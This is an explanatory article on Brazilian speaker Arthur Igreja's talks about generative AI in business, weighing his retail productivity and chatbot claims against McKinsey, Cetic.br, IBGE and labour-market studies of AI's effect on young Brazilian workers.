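# Arthur Igreja on generative AI, jobs and business in Brazil

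## Who is Arthur Igreja, and where does he speak about AI?

Arthur Igreja is a Brazilian speaker and author who explains technology to business audiences. He wrote the book *Conveniência é o Nome do Negócio* ("Convenience Is the Name of the Business") and co-founded the platform AAA Inovação. He speaks at trade fairs, company events and innovation summits. Since the chatbot ChatGPT came out in late 2022, one of his main subjects has been generative AI, artificial intelligence that produces text, images, code or other content in response to instructions. In the talks on record, he encourages companies to use it and asks them to maintain what he calls humanisation (*humanização*), which means keeping personal contact and feeling at the centre of a business as it adopts technology.

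Published accounts of his career are short. Expansão, a news site that covered one of his keynotes, credits him with more than 150 conferences in Brazil and abroad. The site lists the number as part of his CV, so it probably comes from his own publicity, and without a starting date it doesn't show how often he speaks now. MundoCoop, an outlet that covers Brazilian cooperatives, introduces him as a writer and co-founder of AAA Inovação. Other hosts call him a "specialist" or "expert". None of these introductions mentions a degree, a research post or a teaching job, though he may well have them, and being called a "specialist" in an event programme is not a qualification. His role at these events is to interpret the technology, and his factual claims about AI are as reliable as the studies behind them.

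### The technology behind the talks

Researchers worked on generative AI long before it became a keynote topic. In 2022, ordinary people became able to try it on simple online platforms, according to the business school Fundação Dom Cabral (2023). Most of those platforms run on a large language model, a system trained on large amounts of text to predict the next word or piece of a word. During training, a program compares each prediction with the real text and adjusts the model's internal numbers to make a better prediction more likely. After many repetitions, the model can continue almost any text plausibly. Developers then train it further on examples of helpful answers to make a chatbot. Because the method rewards likely wording, a chatbot can write fluent sentences that are wrong.

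An AI agent is a model that uses software tools to carry out a task over many steps, instead of only answering a question. When a customer asks about a late parcel, a chatbot explains the refund policy, while an agent can look up the order, check the delivery record, issue the refund and write to the customer.

These distinctions help in interpreting a remark Igreja made to supermarket owners. Expansão quotes him as saying that robots learn by interacting with us, and that every day they gain an enormous capacity to solve complex problems and to deal quickly with purchases, check-ins and financial matters. These tasks are close to what an agent does, though he does not use the word in the quotation. His account of how the robots learn is less precise. A chatbot can use what a customer typed earlier in the same conversation, and a developer may collect conversations to train a later version,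 but a conversation does not normally change the model's internal numbers by itself. A shop's chatbot may therefore not improve much through use unless the supplier retrains the model or the shop's staff correct the information it draws on.

In the same talk he said that AI automates processes, analyses data and proposes content "without critical capacity", and that thinking remains a human job. This is sound advice if taken as a warning to check AI's output.

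### Convenience, and its limit

O Povo's *Siará Tech Summit reúne diferentes olhares sobre as transformações do presente* (2026), an announcement of speakers for a technology event in the state of Ceará, calls *Conveniência é o Nome do Negócio* a best-seller. The announcement gives no sales figure and does not explain the book's argument, but the title suggests that companies compete on saving customers time and trouble, whatever they sell.

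Igreja gives a more limited version of this idea in his later talks. He told MundoCoop that companies should use "the right technology in the right place", by which he means the transactional side of the business. He thinks many companies do the reverse, putting people where technology would do better and technology where the relationship has more value.

The reasoning seems to run as follows. In some dealings the customer wants only the result, and a person in the middle adds delay. Paying a bill is like this. In others the contact is part of what the customer came for, as when a family asks a bank manager whether it can afford a house, and software that saves ten minutes there may lose the customer. Automating the first kind of dealing also frees staff for the second. Convenience and humanisation then stop competing, because each has its own territory. (The bill and the bank manager are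 illustrations, not Igreja's own cases.)

To put this into practice, a company has to tell the two apart in advance, and Igreja's published remarks offer no rule for doing so. A call about a blocked card may be a simple transaction, but not if the caller is stranded abroad. Customers also differ, and some would rather deal with a machine over a debt because nobody is listening. In addition, the freed hours go to customers only if management keeps the staff, and a company under pressure on costs may prefer to cut the payroll.

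### Stages and audiences

Igreja's talks on AI are best documented for the second half of 2024. He gave a keynote called "Humanising Digital Transformation" on the last day of Expoagas, a supermarket trade fair in Rio Grande do Sul. Expansão gives the date only as "Thursday 22", but the fair takes place in August, and 2024 is the only year since ChatGPT's release in which 22 August fell on a Thursday. He told the audience that generative AI was bringing real revolutions and very positive effects, and cited a forecast from unnamed consultancies of large productivity gains in retail. He also cited research from unnamed consultancies that people feel lonelier and more anxious, and concluded that brands should keep putting humanisation first. He said the best proof was that everyone had come to the fair in person.

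On Tuesday 5 November, a date that also fits 2024, he gave a talk titled "Joint Evolution: AI Empowering Humans" to more than 200 executives, directors and other leaders at an event run by Meta, a Brazilian IT company (not the owner of Facebook). According to the company's summary, he placed people at the centre of digital transformation. Later that month, apparently in the same year, he was due to give a talk titled "The best of technology with the best of people" at the CoopsParty Summit in Goiânia. The cooperative movement's organisation in the state of Goiás ran the summit with a local Catholic university. MundoCoop expected more than 1,000 people, including cooperative leaders, members and employees, students, start-ups and investors.

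The three titles are nearly interchangeable. Igreja appears to have had one core message that season and adapted it to each audience, as is normal in his trade, so the three accounts do not offer separate analyses of supermarkets, large companies and cooperatives. His examples are mostly about serving customers and running processes more efficiently, which is unsurprising because so many of his listeners buy technology or manage the people who use it.

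By the following year, much of that public had probably tried the tools. OpenAI's *Desbloqueando oportunidades econômicas para o Brasil* (2025) ranks Brazil among the three countries with the highest weekly use of ChatGPT, with more than 140 million messages a day. OpenAI makes ChatGPT and published the figures to promote its value to the Brazilian economy, but only OpenAI can count the messages. A speaker now has less need to explain what a chatbot is to such an audience, and should tell them something they have not learned from using one.

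On 23 September 2026, O Povo announced Igreja as a confirmed speaker at the Siará Tech Summit. The other speakers included the geophysicist and science communicator Sérgio Sacani, Nina Silva, who works on digital transformation and inclusion, and the singer Ricardo Chaves, who was to give a "talk-show" on long careers and personal branding. The announcement describes Igreja as someone who explains what technological change means in practice for companies and professionals, and how innovation and behaviour interact in business decisions. It lists his themes as AI, digital transformation and the future of work. Registration was free, so the summit was open to a wider public than the invited executives of 2024.

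Igreja also has a column in the technology section of the Brazilian portal iG. The section's menu listed it in October 2026, as seen on the page of *A esperança venceu o medo* (2026), a piece by fellow columnist Pedro Cortella. The menu does not show when Igreja began the column, how often he writes it or what he has argued there about AI.

### What kind of evidence this is

Almost everything above comes from people with an interest in the event going well, which matters most for the Meta talk. The host's summary doesn't quote Igreja, so the claim that adaptability, creativity and empathy will make the difference may be his wording or the company's. At the same event, the company launched a joint venture selling AI products, demonstrated its own systems, and presented research warning that firms that neglect people and human connection risk getting no competitive advantage from AI. Igreja's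 reported message closely matches that research. He may agree with it, but a host writing up its own event would also tend to remember the parts of his talk that fitted.

The O Povo announcement has a different weakness, which is that it reads as promotion, although it isn't labeled as paid content. Its byline is "Estúdio O POVO" rather than a named reporter, and it closes by inviting readers to register. It is good evidence of how the summit wanted the public to see Igreja, but it does not quote him, so it provides no evidence of his opinions.

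Direct quotations are better evidence, and both Expansão and MundoCoop print several. Expansão reported on a talk that had taken place. MundoCoop published a preview, so its quotations show what Igreja said beforehand, not what the audience in Goiânia heard. In both cases someone else selected the sentences, and qualifications tend to be cut first when a long talk is reduced to a few paragraphs. Igreja may have shown the unnamed consultancies' names on a slide, for example, or he may never have given them.

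A full recording would settle such questions, and a signed column would be better still, because he would have chosen and checked the words himself. Either would show that a forecast was his and on what grounds he made it, but not that it was correct.

Keynote speaking is a paid profession, although none of these texts states what Igreja earned or whether a given host paid him. Organisers rarely book someone to tell their guests that a technology will disappoint them, especially when the host sells it. Speakers therefore have reason to stress opportunity and give only warnings that the audience can comfortably accept. Few managers would object to "Do not lose the human side", for example, and they could follow it without cancelling a purchase. This doesn't show that Igreja is insincere, and he insists on humanisation consistently across very different hosts. But it does make his optimism,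 on its own, weak evidence of what AI will do for a company.

The written record also varies by date, and is reasonably good for August to November 2024 but poor for 2023 and 2025. For 2026 it consists of an announcement and a menu entry, neither of which contains a statement by him about AI. Videos and broadcast interviews may fill some of these gaps, but the event reports don't show how many exist. The checkable quotations therefore describe the AI of 2024, when the tools his listeners knew were mostly chatbots and image generators.

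## What does he tell companies about AI, and do the claims hold?

Igreja made his most specific business claim on record at the Expoagas supermarket fair on 22 August 2024. According to Expansão, he said reports from global consultancies pointed to productivity gains of more than US$240 billion in retail alone within "three to five years". The fair ran from 20 to 22 August at the Porto Alegre site of FIERGS, the industry federation of Rio Grande do Sul (FIERGS, 2024).

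### Where the US$240 billion comes from

Expansão names no consultancy, but the figure matches the lower end of a McKinsey estimate. *LLM to ROI*, a McKinsey article on generative AI in retail, puts the potential value to retailers at US$240 billion to US$390 billion. The article mentions a model that OpenAI released in May 2024, so it cannot be much older than the keynote. The range is probably older, since the trade publication Practical Ecommerce gives the same figures in an account of McKinsey's June 2023 report, *The economic potential of generative AI*.

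The estimate is worldwide. McKinsey equates it with a rise of 1.2 to 1.9 percentage points in the industry's profit margin, and if US$240 billion is 1.2% of sales, total sales are US$20 trillion, far more than the shops of any one country sell in a year. The estimate is also annual, as Practical Ecommerce states. Igreja's sentence doesn't make that clear, and a listener could easily have taken US$240 billion to be the total for the whole period. On McKinsey's estimate, five years at full effect would be worth at least US$1.2 trillion.

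His wording departs from the source most on timing. McKinsey estimated the value of 63 uses of generative AI "if use cases were fully implemented", as quoted in Axios' *Where AI's productivity revolution will strike first* (2023). This is an estimate of potential. A forecast would also need to estimate how many companies will adopt the tools and when, which McKinsey declined to do. A spokesperson told Axios that the pace depended on companies' decisions and that it would "undoubtedly take years". Igreja's "three to five years" must come from another consultancy or his own judgement, and his "will be" is firmer than anything McKinsey said. But he did choose the low end of the range, and it is too early to call his forecast wrong because its window runs from August 2027 to August 2029.

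Early signs suggest slow progress. When McKinsey surveyed more than 50 retail executives for its article, most were running or expanding pilots, but only two said they had successfully implemented generative AI across their organisations. Progress was similar in Europe two years later. EuroCommerce's *European retailers face a €240* (2026), a press release for a joint study with McKinsey, reports that most retailers have yet to turn AI into measurable financial results. Eight in ten executives in that study thought it too early to judge the effect on operating earnings, according to Vinetur's *McKinsey says AI could add €320 billion to European retail*.

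(The European study has a confusingly similar headline figure of €240 billion to €320 billion over five years. It covers one continent and appeared almost two years after the keynote, so it can't be Igreja's source.)

For a supermarket chain with R$100 million in annual sales, a margin gain of 1.2 to 1.9 percentage points means R$1.2 million to R$1.9 million more profit a year. If the chain now keeps 3% of its sales as profit, or R$3 million, its profit would rise by 40% to 63%. When margins are this thin, a small saving on each sale can raise profit substantially, which helps to explain why the figure appeals to this audience.

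The calculation is only a rough guide because it applies a world average to one chain and assumes that every use is in place and working. It also leaves out competitors. If they make the same savings, some of the money will go to shoppers as lower prices.

An AI transformation usually costs 1.5% to 5% of revenue in sustained spending, according to Vinetur's summary of the European study. For the same chain, that would be R$1.5 million to R$5 million. One can't simply subtract this from the gain, because the spending covers all kinds of AI, while McKinsey's 2023 estimate covers only generative AI. Still, a chain near the top of the cost range would need far more than R$1.9 million in benefits to make a net gain. McKinsey sells advice on such projects, so it has no obvious reason to exaggerate their cost.

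### Do the robots learn from customers every day?

Igreja's second hopeful claim was that robots learn "through interaction with us" and improve their answers daily. This is only partly right, and the error could cost a retailer money.

McKinsey describes how a retail chatbot works. A customer writes, for instance, that she is planning a dinner for eight people, one of them vegetarian, and wants to spend R$300. The language model interprets her request and retrieves information from other systems, such as the shop's product list and perhaps a separate program that predicts her preferences from past purchases. It then writes a reply.

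If the chatbot recommends a soup that contains beef stock and she points this out, it can use her correction for the rest of that conversation, but the next customer may well get the same bad recommendation.

An employee can prevent this by correcting the product list, which takes minutes and can help the next customer who asks. The developer can also retrain the model, which is slower. To do so, the developer stores conversations, has people mark the good and bad answers, adjusts the model's internal numbers using those examples, tests the new version and replaces the old one. How often that happens depends on the developer and on whether the shop and the law allow it to use the conversations. Developers have good reason not to let a model retrain itself on every chat, since customers are sometimes wrong and a few would deliberately teach it false prices.

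Some parts of the system may change daily. A program that predicts purchases can take in each day's sales overnight, and a customer's order history grows each time she shops. If Igreja meant the whole service, including its databases, his claim is defensible. But McKinsey also tells retailers to invest in product design and to test the chatbot frequently with users, so they can adjust how it handles messages. A supermarket that expects its chatbot to improve unaided will budget too little for this work. Before signing, a buyer should ask the supplier what changes after a customer complains, who makes the change and how soon.

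Igreja also said that robots deal with customers' requests very quickly, and this claim has better support. In McKinsey's controlled experiments, customers using an early version of a chatbot completed an order in 50% to 70% less time than customers using a traditional shopping app. McKinsey does not give the number of participants, and it builds such chatbots for clients. It estimates that customers would have to spend 2% to 4% more per order to justify the cost of running the language model, and that increase may not cover the cost of developing the chatbot. For retailers unwilling to invest that much, McKinsey suggests a search box that accepts questions in everyday language and returns a list of products. This is cheaper, and a list leaves less room for false or offensive text.

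In the keynote, Igreja warns about errors, saying that AI proposes content "without critical capacity". McKinsey similarly warns that in retail, even a 1% error rate could produce millions of mistakes that customers see. A regional chain would have fewer, but at that rate a hypothetical 200,000 conversations a year would still produce 2,000 bad answers that someone has to find.

### Staying human as business advice

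In the keynote, Igreja also warned that brands must stay human because people feel lonelier and more anxious. He added that the values people now rate as important relate to feelings, experiences and connections.

Even if people are lonelier, it doesn't follow that they will choose a supermarket because it offers human contact. A lonely customer may enjoy a chat at the checkout and still buy rice wherever it is cheapest. A chain could test the idea by keeping more staff at the tills in some shops and automating the tills in others, then comparing how many customers come back. Igreja's proof was that everyone had come to the fair in person. That is weak evidence about shoppers, because people go to trade fairs to meet suppliers and close deals.

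He returned to the theme on 5 November 2024 at the event run by the IT company Meta. According to the company's summary, he presented AI as a way to unlock human potential, a more hopeful framing than the one he gave the supermarkets. The Digital Transformation Index, which Meta produces with Fundação Dom Cabral and which was presented that day, offered a stronger business argument for humanisation. The researchers warned that AI could become a commodity for companies that neglect people. If every competitor can buy the same software, it gives none of them an advantage, and a company has to stand out in some other way.

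Brazilian data support the first half of that argument. In Cetic.br's *TIC Empresas 2025*, a national survey of companies' use of technology, 80% of the firms using AI had bought ready-made software or systems. The second half is less certain, because companies can stand out through low prices, a good location or customer data that no competitor has, as well as through human contact. Humanisation seems a sensible strategy for a small shop whose owner knows the regulars, but it remains unproven as a rule for every company.

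Later that month Igreja gave cooperatives the most practical version of his advice, telling them to use technology for transactions and people for relationships. Many Brazilian firms will find the two hard to separate. Cetic.br found that 68% of companies sold online in 2025, and 79% of those did so through WhatsApp or similar messaging services, a channel especially common among small firms. A customer who orders a birthday cake on WhatsApp is both making a purchase and talking to the baker. Handing the whole exchange to a chatbot would save labour, but the customer might miss talking to the baker.

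### How many Brazilian companies use AI?

The retail figure is the only forecast with a date in the published accounts of Igreja's talks. They include no prediction of how many Brazilian companies will adopt AI and no advice that uses the term "AI agents". He came closest to discussing agents at Expoagas, where he mentioned robots that handle purchases and check-ins. His advice on adoption, all from 2024, is general. He tells companies to use the technology, keep learning about it and leave the thinking to people.

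Two surveys measured AI use among Brazilian companies. Cetic.br, a research centre that tracks internet use in Brazil, interviewed 4,174 firms by telephone. IBGE, the national statistics office, covered larger industrial firms in its *Pesquisa de Inovação Semestral* (2025), which it labels experimental and asks readers to treat with caution.

| Survey | Companies covered | Period | Share using AI | Earlier result |
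|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cetic.br | All firms with 10 or more people | February 2025 to January 2026 | 17% | 13% in 2024 |
| Cetic.br | 10 to 49 people | Same | 15% | 10% in 2024 |
| Cetic.br | 250 or more people | Same | 50% | 38% in 2024 |
| IBGE | Industrial firms with 100 or more people (10,167 firms) | 2024 | 41.9% | 16.9% in 2022 |

The gap between the totals of 17% and 41.9% mostly reflects company size. Small firms make up most of Cetic.br's total, while IBGE leaves out any firm with fewer than 100 people. The surveys are much closer for the largest firms. IBGE found AI in 57.5% of industrial companies with 500 or more people. Igreja's audiences in 2024 were similarly mixed. The executives at Meta's event probably came from companies where AI was already fairly common, but a small supermarket owner at Expoagas probably did not. Cetic.br's 2025 figure for commerce, which includes wholesalers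 and vehicle repair shops as well as retailers, was 17%, the same as the national average. Neither survey covers businesses with fewer than ten people, such as corner shops.

At Expoagas, Igreja said that generative AI was bringing "real revolutions". That was premature for most Brazilian companies in 2024. The share of firms using AI in Cetic.br's survey was 13% in both 2023 and 2024, then rose to 17%, the first increase since Cetic.br began measuring AI use in 2021. Tools associated with generative AI account for much of the change. Among firms that used AI, the share using it to generate written or spoken language rose from 20% to 30% in a year, but that is still only about 5% of all firms surveyed. The true figure may be higher, because employees can use ChatGPT on their own accounts without the knowledge of the person who answers the survey.

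The Digital Transformation Index might have added a measure of how well companies use AI, but Meta's preview doesn't give a sample size or an adoption rate.

Cetic.br's analysts, drawing on international studies as well as their own, say that firms are experimenting with new technology mainly in secondary tasks, with little effect on their main operations. They attribute the slow pace much more to cost, uncertain regulation and the difficulty of changing how people work than to firms not understanding the technology. For example, a personalised chatbot would draw on customer records. Customer-management software has been on the market for many years, but only 31% of Brazilian firms used it in 2025. A keynote speaker can explain what AI does and make managers want it, but firms have to do most of the work that Cetic.br describes after the talk.

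## What does he say about jobs, skills and education, and what does the evidence show?

Igreja has said little in print about jobs. Published accounts of his talks contain three relevant statements, all from August to November 2024. In them, he discusses how people and machines should divide work, but he does not name a profession that will shrink or say how many people may lose their jobs.

At Expoagas on 22 August, Igreja began by warning that "we cannot make everything artificial and technological", Expansão reported. He said AI proposes content but lacks critical capacity, so people have to do the thinking and keep seeking knowledge to use it well. He was warning about careless use, and didn't suggest that anyone in the hall might lose a job to the software.

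Igreja's talk at the Meta AI Experience on 5 November was more hopeful. In Meta's paraphrase, he said that adaptability, creativity and empathy will make the real difference in the future, whatever the technology can do. Meta's account of the talk doesn't mention job losses.

Later that month, before the cooperatives' summit in Goiânia, Igreja came closest to saying whether AI replaces people or assists them. He told MundoCoop that generative AI lets people expand their capacities and skills, and gave the example of someone who develops software without knowing how to program. He also warned that organisations must work harder to adapt as the changes around them grow.

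The accounts contain nothing about how schools should respond. His advice to keep learning was for adults already in work.

### Why he may be right

Most jobs combine several tasks. A credit analyst at a cooperative gathers documents, calculates how much a farmer can repay, and must tactfully explain why the loan is smaller than the farmer wanted. If software takes over the first two tasks, the analyst may keep the job and spend more of the day explaining loan decisions to farmers.

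Research on automation has moved towards this view. In 2013, Carl Frey and Michael Osborne estimated that 47% of US jobs were at high risk of automation. Critics objected that they had treated whole occupations as automatable, when a machine may take over only some of the tasks. In *Inteligência artificial, automação do trabalho, empregabilidade e previdência social*, a study for Brazil's Chamber of Deputies, Lopes, Queiroz and colleagues (2026) agree with the later task-by-task research. They expect AI to affect many professions without eliminating them, and consider workers' adaptation fundamental in the long run.

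Uncertainty about which jobs will disappear is a reason to value adaptability, because someone who can learn a new task quickly depends less on having guessed the right profession at 18. Igreja may be showing good judgement by not discussing particular professions.

Human empathy is valuable even when a machine could do the job well. A widow arranging a funeral may want to deal with a person even if a chatbot would make no mistakes. It is harder to argue that creativity belongs only to humans. Lopes and colleagues include a chapter on how AI now affects creative work as well as repetitive tasks.

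### Does thinking remain a human job?

Igreja made his remark about critical capacity in 2024, and AI has improved a great deal since. In *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025), Mazeika and colleagues gave AI agents real paid freelance projects and counted how often the result was at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects. Agents have improved since, so that score understates what they can do now.

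The index measures results, and a model might produce good ones without doing anything Igreja would call criticism. But a client expects a freelancer to notice when a draft doesn't meet the brief. An agent that regularly satisfied clients would have to notice this at least some of the time, unless it could produce surprisingly good work without doing so.

A score also can't show how an agent reached its result, such as whether it relied on its first attempt or preferred its own draft to a better one by a person. Either habit would be close to what most people mean by a lack of critical capacity.

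Whether AI in late 2026 is still "without critical capacity" therefore depends on how well a model judges its own work, which the index doesn't measure directly. Igreja's advice to keep a person thinking about the output is sound either way, because someone has to answer for the mistakes. But it is a less secure basis for a career, since that person may have less to correct as models improve.

Checking AI's work also takes skill. A lawyer needs to have read many contracts to catch a bad clause in one that AI has drafted, and lawyers have usually done much of that reading as juniors. The advice to leave the thinking to people depends on enough people still getting the junior jobs where they learn to do it.

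### What has happened to young workers in Brazil?

In *Inteligência artificial generativa e mercado de trabalho no Brasil*, an article for the economics institute FGV IBRE, Daniel Duque looked for early effects of generative AI on employment and pay. Paulo Peruchetti, Fernando de Holanda Barbosa Filho and Janaína Feijó had earlier found that almost 30 million people in Brazil, or 29.6% of those in work, had occupations with some exposure to generative AI in the third quarter of 2025. About 5.2 million were in the most exposed group. The summary above Duque's article describes the 30 million as affected, but exposure means that AI could do or change part of the job, and Duque warns that this is not the same as actual impact.

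To look for actual effects, Duque used PNAD Contínua, the national household survey, from the first quarter of 2022 to the second quarter of 2025. He couldn't simply follow people in exposed occupations, because if AI had already pushed some receptionists into other work, the remaining receptionists would no longer represent the original group.

He therefore fixed exposure at its level before ChatGPT. He used the survey for the third quarter of 2022 to calculate how likely a person was to work in a highly exposed occupation, given their age, sex, schooling, race, state and whether they lived in an urban or rural area. A young woman with a degree in the city of São Paulo would probably score much higher than an older man with little schooling in the rural north-east. He gave people interviewed in later quarters the score for their profile, whatever job they had.

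Next, he split the sample into three age groups (18 to 29, 30 to 44 and 45 to 59). Within each, he measured how employment and real earnings changed each quarter among high-scoring profiles relative to low-scoring ones. He allowed for anything that affected all the urban or all the rural residents of a state in a given quarter, such as a local recession.

High-scoring profiles might already have been gaining or losing ground before ChatGPT, so he also subtracted the earlier trend:

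*adjusted effect = estimated effect − (quarters since the base period × earlier trend per quarter)*

Among people aged 18 to 29, the more exposed profiles became less likely to have a job than the less exposed ones, and the gap widened through 2024 and 2025. Their relative earnings also fell. For the two older groups, the effects on employment stayed around zero. The effects on earnings mostly did too, although Duque notes a negative trend in the most recent quarters.

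Duque shows the size of these falls in charts and gives no headline percentage in the text. Each estimate is for the full difference between having no chance of being in a highly exposed occupation and being certain to be in one. If an estimate were −0.10, two groups whose exposure scores differed by 20 percentage points would differ by only 2 points in employment. The falls are also relative, so youth employment as a whole could have risen over the same period.

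It is unclear how much of this is due to AI. Duque points out that the exposure index measures what the technology could do, not who adopted it, and that the period is short. The correction for earlier trends is also weak, because it relies on only three full quarters of data before ChatGPT and extends their trend at least eleven quarters by the end of the study. By then, an error of 0.1 in the quarterly trend would grow to at least 1.1. Young people who left work to study also count as not employed.

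Low adoption is another reason for caution. Most Brazilian firms were not using AI in 2024, so a large effect that early would be surprising, even allowing for employees who had their own chatbot accounts.

Even so, the age pattern is what one would expect if AI were taking over beginners' tasks. Luis Cláudio Kubota, an economist at the government research institute Ipea, predicted in Correio Braziliense (2025) that newcomers would struggle to enter many careers, including law, programming and audiovisual work, because the mechanical tasks firms give beginners are easy to automate. Duque's results are best read as an early warning about entry-level jobs, not as evidence of a general collapse in employment.

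### How many jobs could AI replace?

Regional estimates also give little support to predictions of mass replacement. Gmyrek, Winkler and Garganta (2024), in *Buffer or Bottleneck?*, studied Latin America for the International Labour Organization (ILO) and the World Bank. The World Bank's *Generative AI and Jobs in Latin America and the Caribbean* gives the main results:

| Possible effect of generative AI | Share of jobs in the region |
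|---|---|
| Some exposure | 26–38% |
| Higher productivity | 8–14% |
| Risk of full automation | 2–5% |

On these figures, jobs that AI could make more productive far outnumber those it could fully automate, which fits Igreja's claim that AI expands what people can do. But poor digital access and infrastructure hold back up to half of the jobs that could benefit, about 17 million, and workers can't overcome that just by being adaptable.

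At least half of the exposed jobs appear in neither of the lower two rows, so the estimates don't show what will happen to them. The automation estimate of 2% to 5% is also based on what generative AI could do at the time. Models have become more capable since then, so the share of jobs that could technically be automated may now be higher, though firms may take years to automate them.

The Chamber of Deputies' two studies see both opportunities and risks for workers. Nazareno, Garnitskiy and Lima (2026), three of the Chamber's legislative consultants, compare the argument that AI replaces workers with the argument that it complements them and creates new opportunities. They place AI in a long history of technologies that have reshaped labour markets. Lopes and colleagues expect new occupations, such as training algorithms, but see risks during the transition, especially in the short term,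 and call for retraining and social protection. Leonid Garnitskiy worked on both studies, so they aren't fully independent. Each represents its authors' views, not the Chamber's.

### Where advice about adaptability runs out

This evidence is more encouraging for the people Igreja usually addresses than for young people starting work. An experienced manager already has a job, knows the customers and can use AI to do more. Duque found little sign of harm to employment in that age range. Demand for AI skills is also growing. The consultancy PwC found that Brazilian job advertisements asking for them rose by 30.3% in a year, against 7.5% worldwide, Correio Braziliense reported. Kubota agreed that firms increasingly want people experienced with AI, but he had doubts about newcomers.

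Beginners have less experience to draw on when they need to adapt. Suppose a law firm used to take ten trainees a year and now takes six because AI does the first review of documents. Being adaptable may help an applicant get one of the six places, but making every applicant more adaptable would not bring back the other four. It could help them find different work, and new technologies have created plenty of it in the past, but someone has to offer that work and pay them while they learn.

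Duque notes that studies of well-defined tasks often find the largest productivity gains from generative AI among less experienced workers. That should make beginners more attractive to hire, yet a firm can give the tool to a senior employee instead of hiring a beginner. This saves money now, but if most firms do it, they will have fewer experienced people to hire in ten years. Each firm still has little reason to train staff whom a competitor may later recruit.

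Igreja speaks to executives, who decide how many trainees to take and which tasks to give them. Advising them to keep some routine work for beginners would give "people at the centre" a practical meaning, but the published accounts of his talks contain no such advice.

### What should people learn?

Lopes and colleagues agree with Igreja that knowing how to operate the tools is not enough. They recommend that teacher training and education policy also develop the critical skills to deal with AI's social and cultural effects. This recommendation is not evidence that critical thinking protects anyone's job.

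Igreja's remark about software complicates his advice to keep thinking. A shop owner who can't program can ask AI for an app that tracks orders and see whether it handles today's orders correctly, but may not know whether it exposes customers' addresses to strangers. AI lowers the skill needed to make the app much more than the skill needed to check it, so a student who took his example as a reason not to learn programming would give up some of the critical capacity he wants people to keep.

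The Federal University of Goiás offers one way to learn both. Students on its AI degree, which began in 2019, work on projects for partner companies through the university's AI centre and receive a research grant, according to Correio Braziliense. This gives them practical experience before they are hired. The course coordinator puts the dropout rate at 3.5%, which is low for an exact-sciences degree, but AI students are probably among the easiest to place in jobs. Trainees in accounting or law would need a similar arrangement, with employers willing to give them work that software can do faster.
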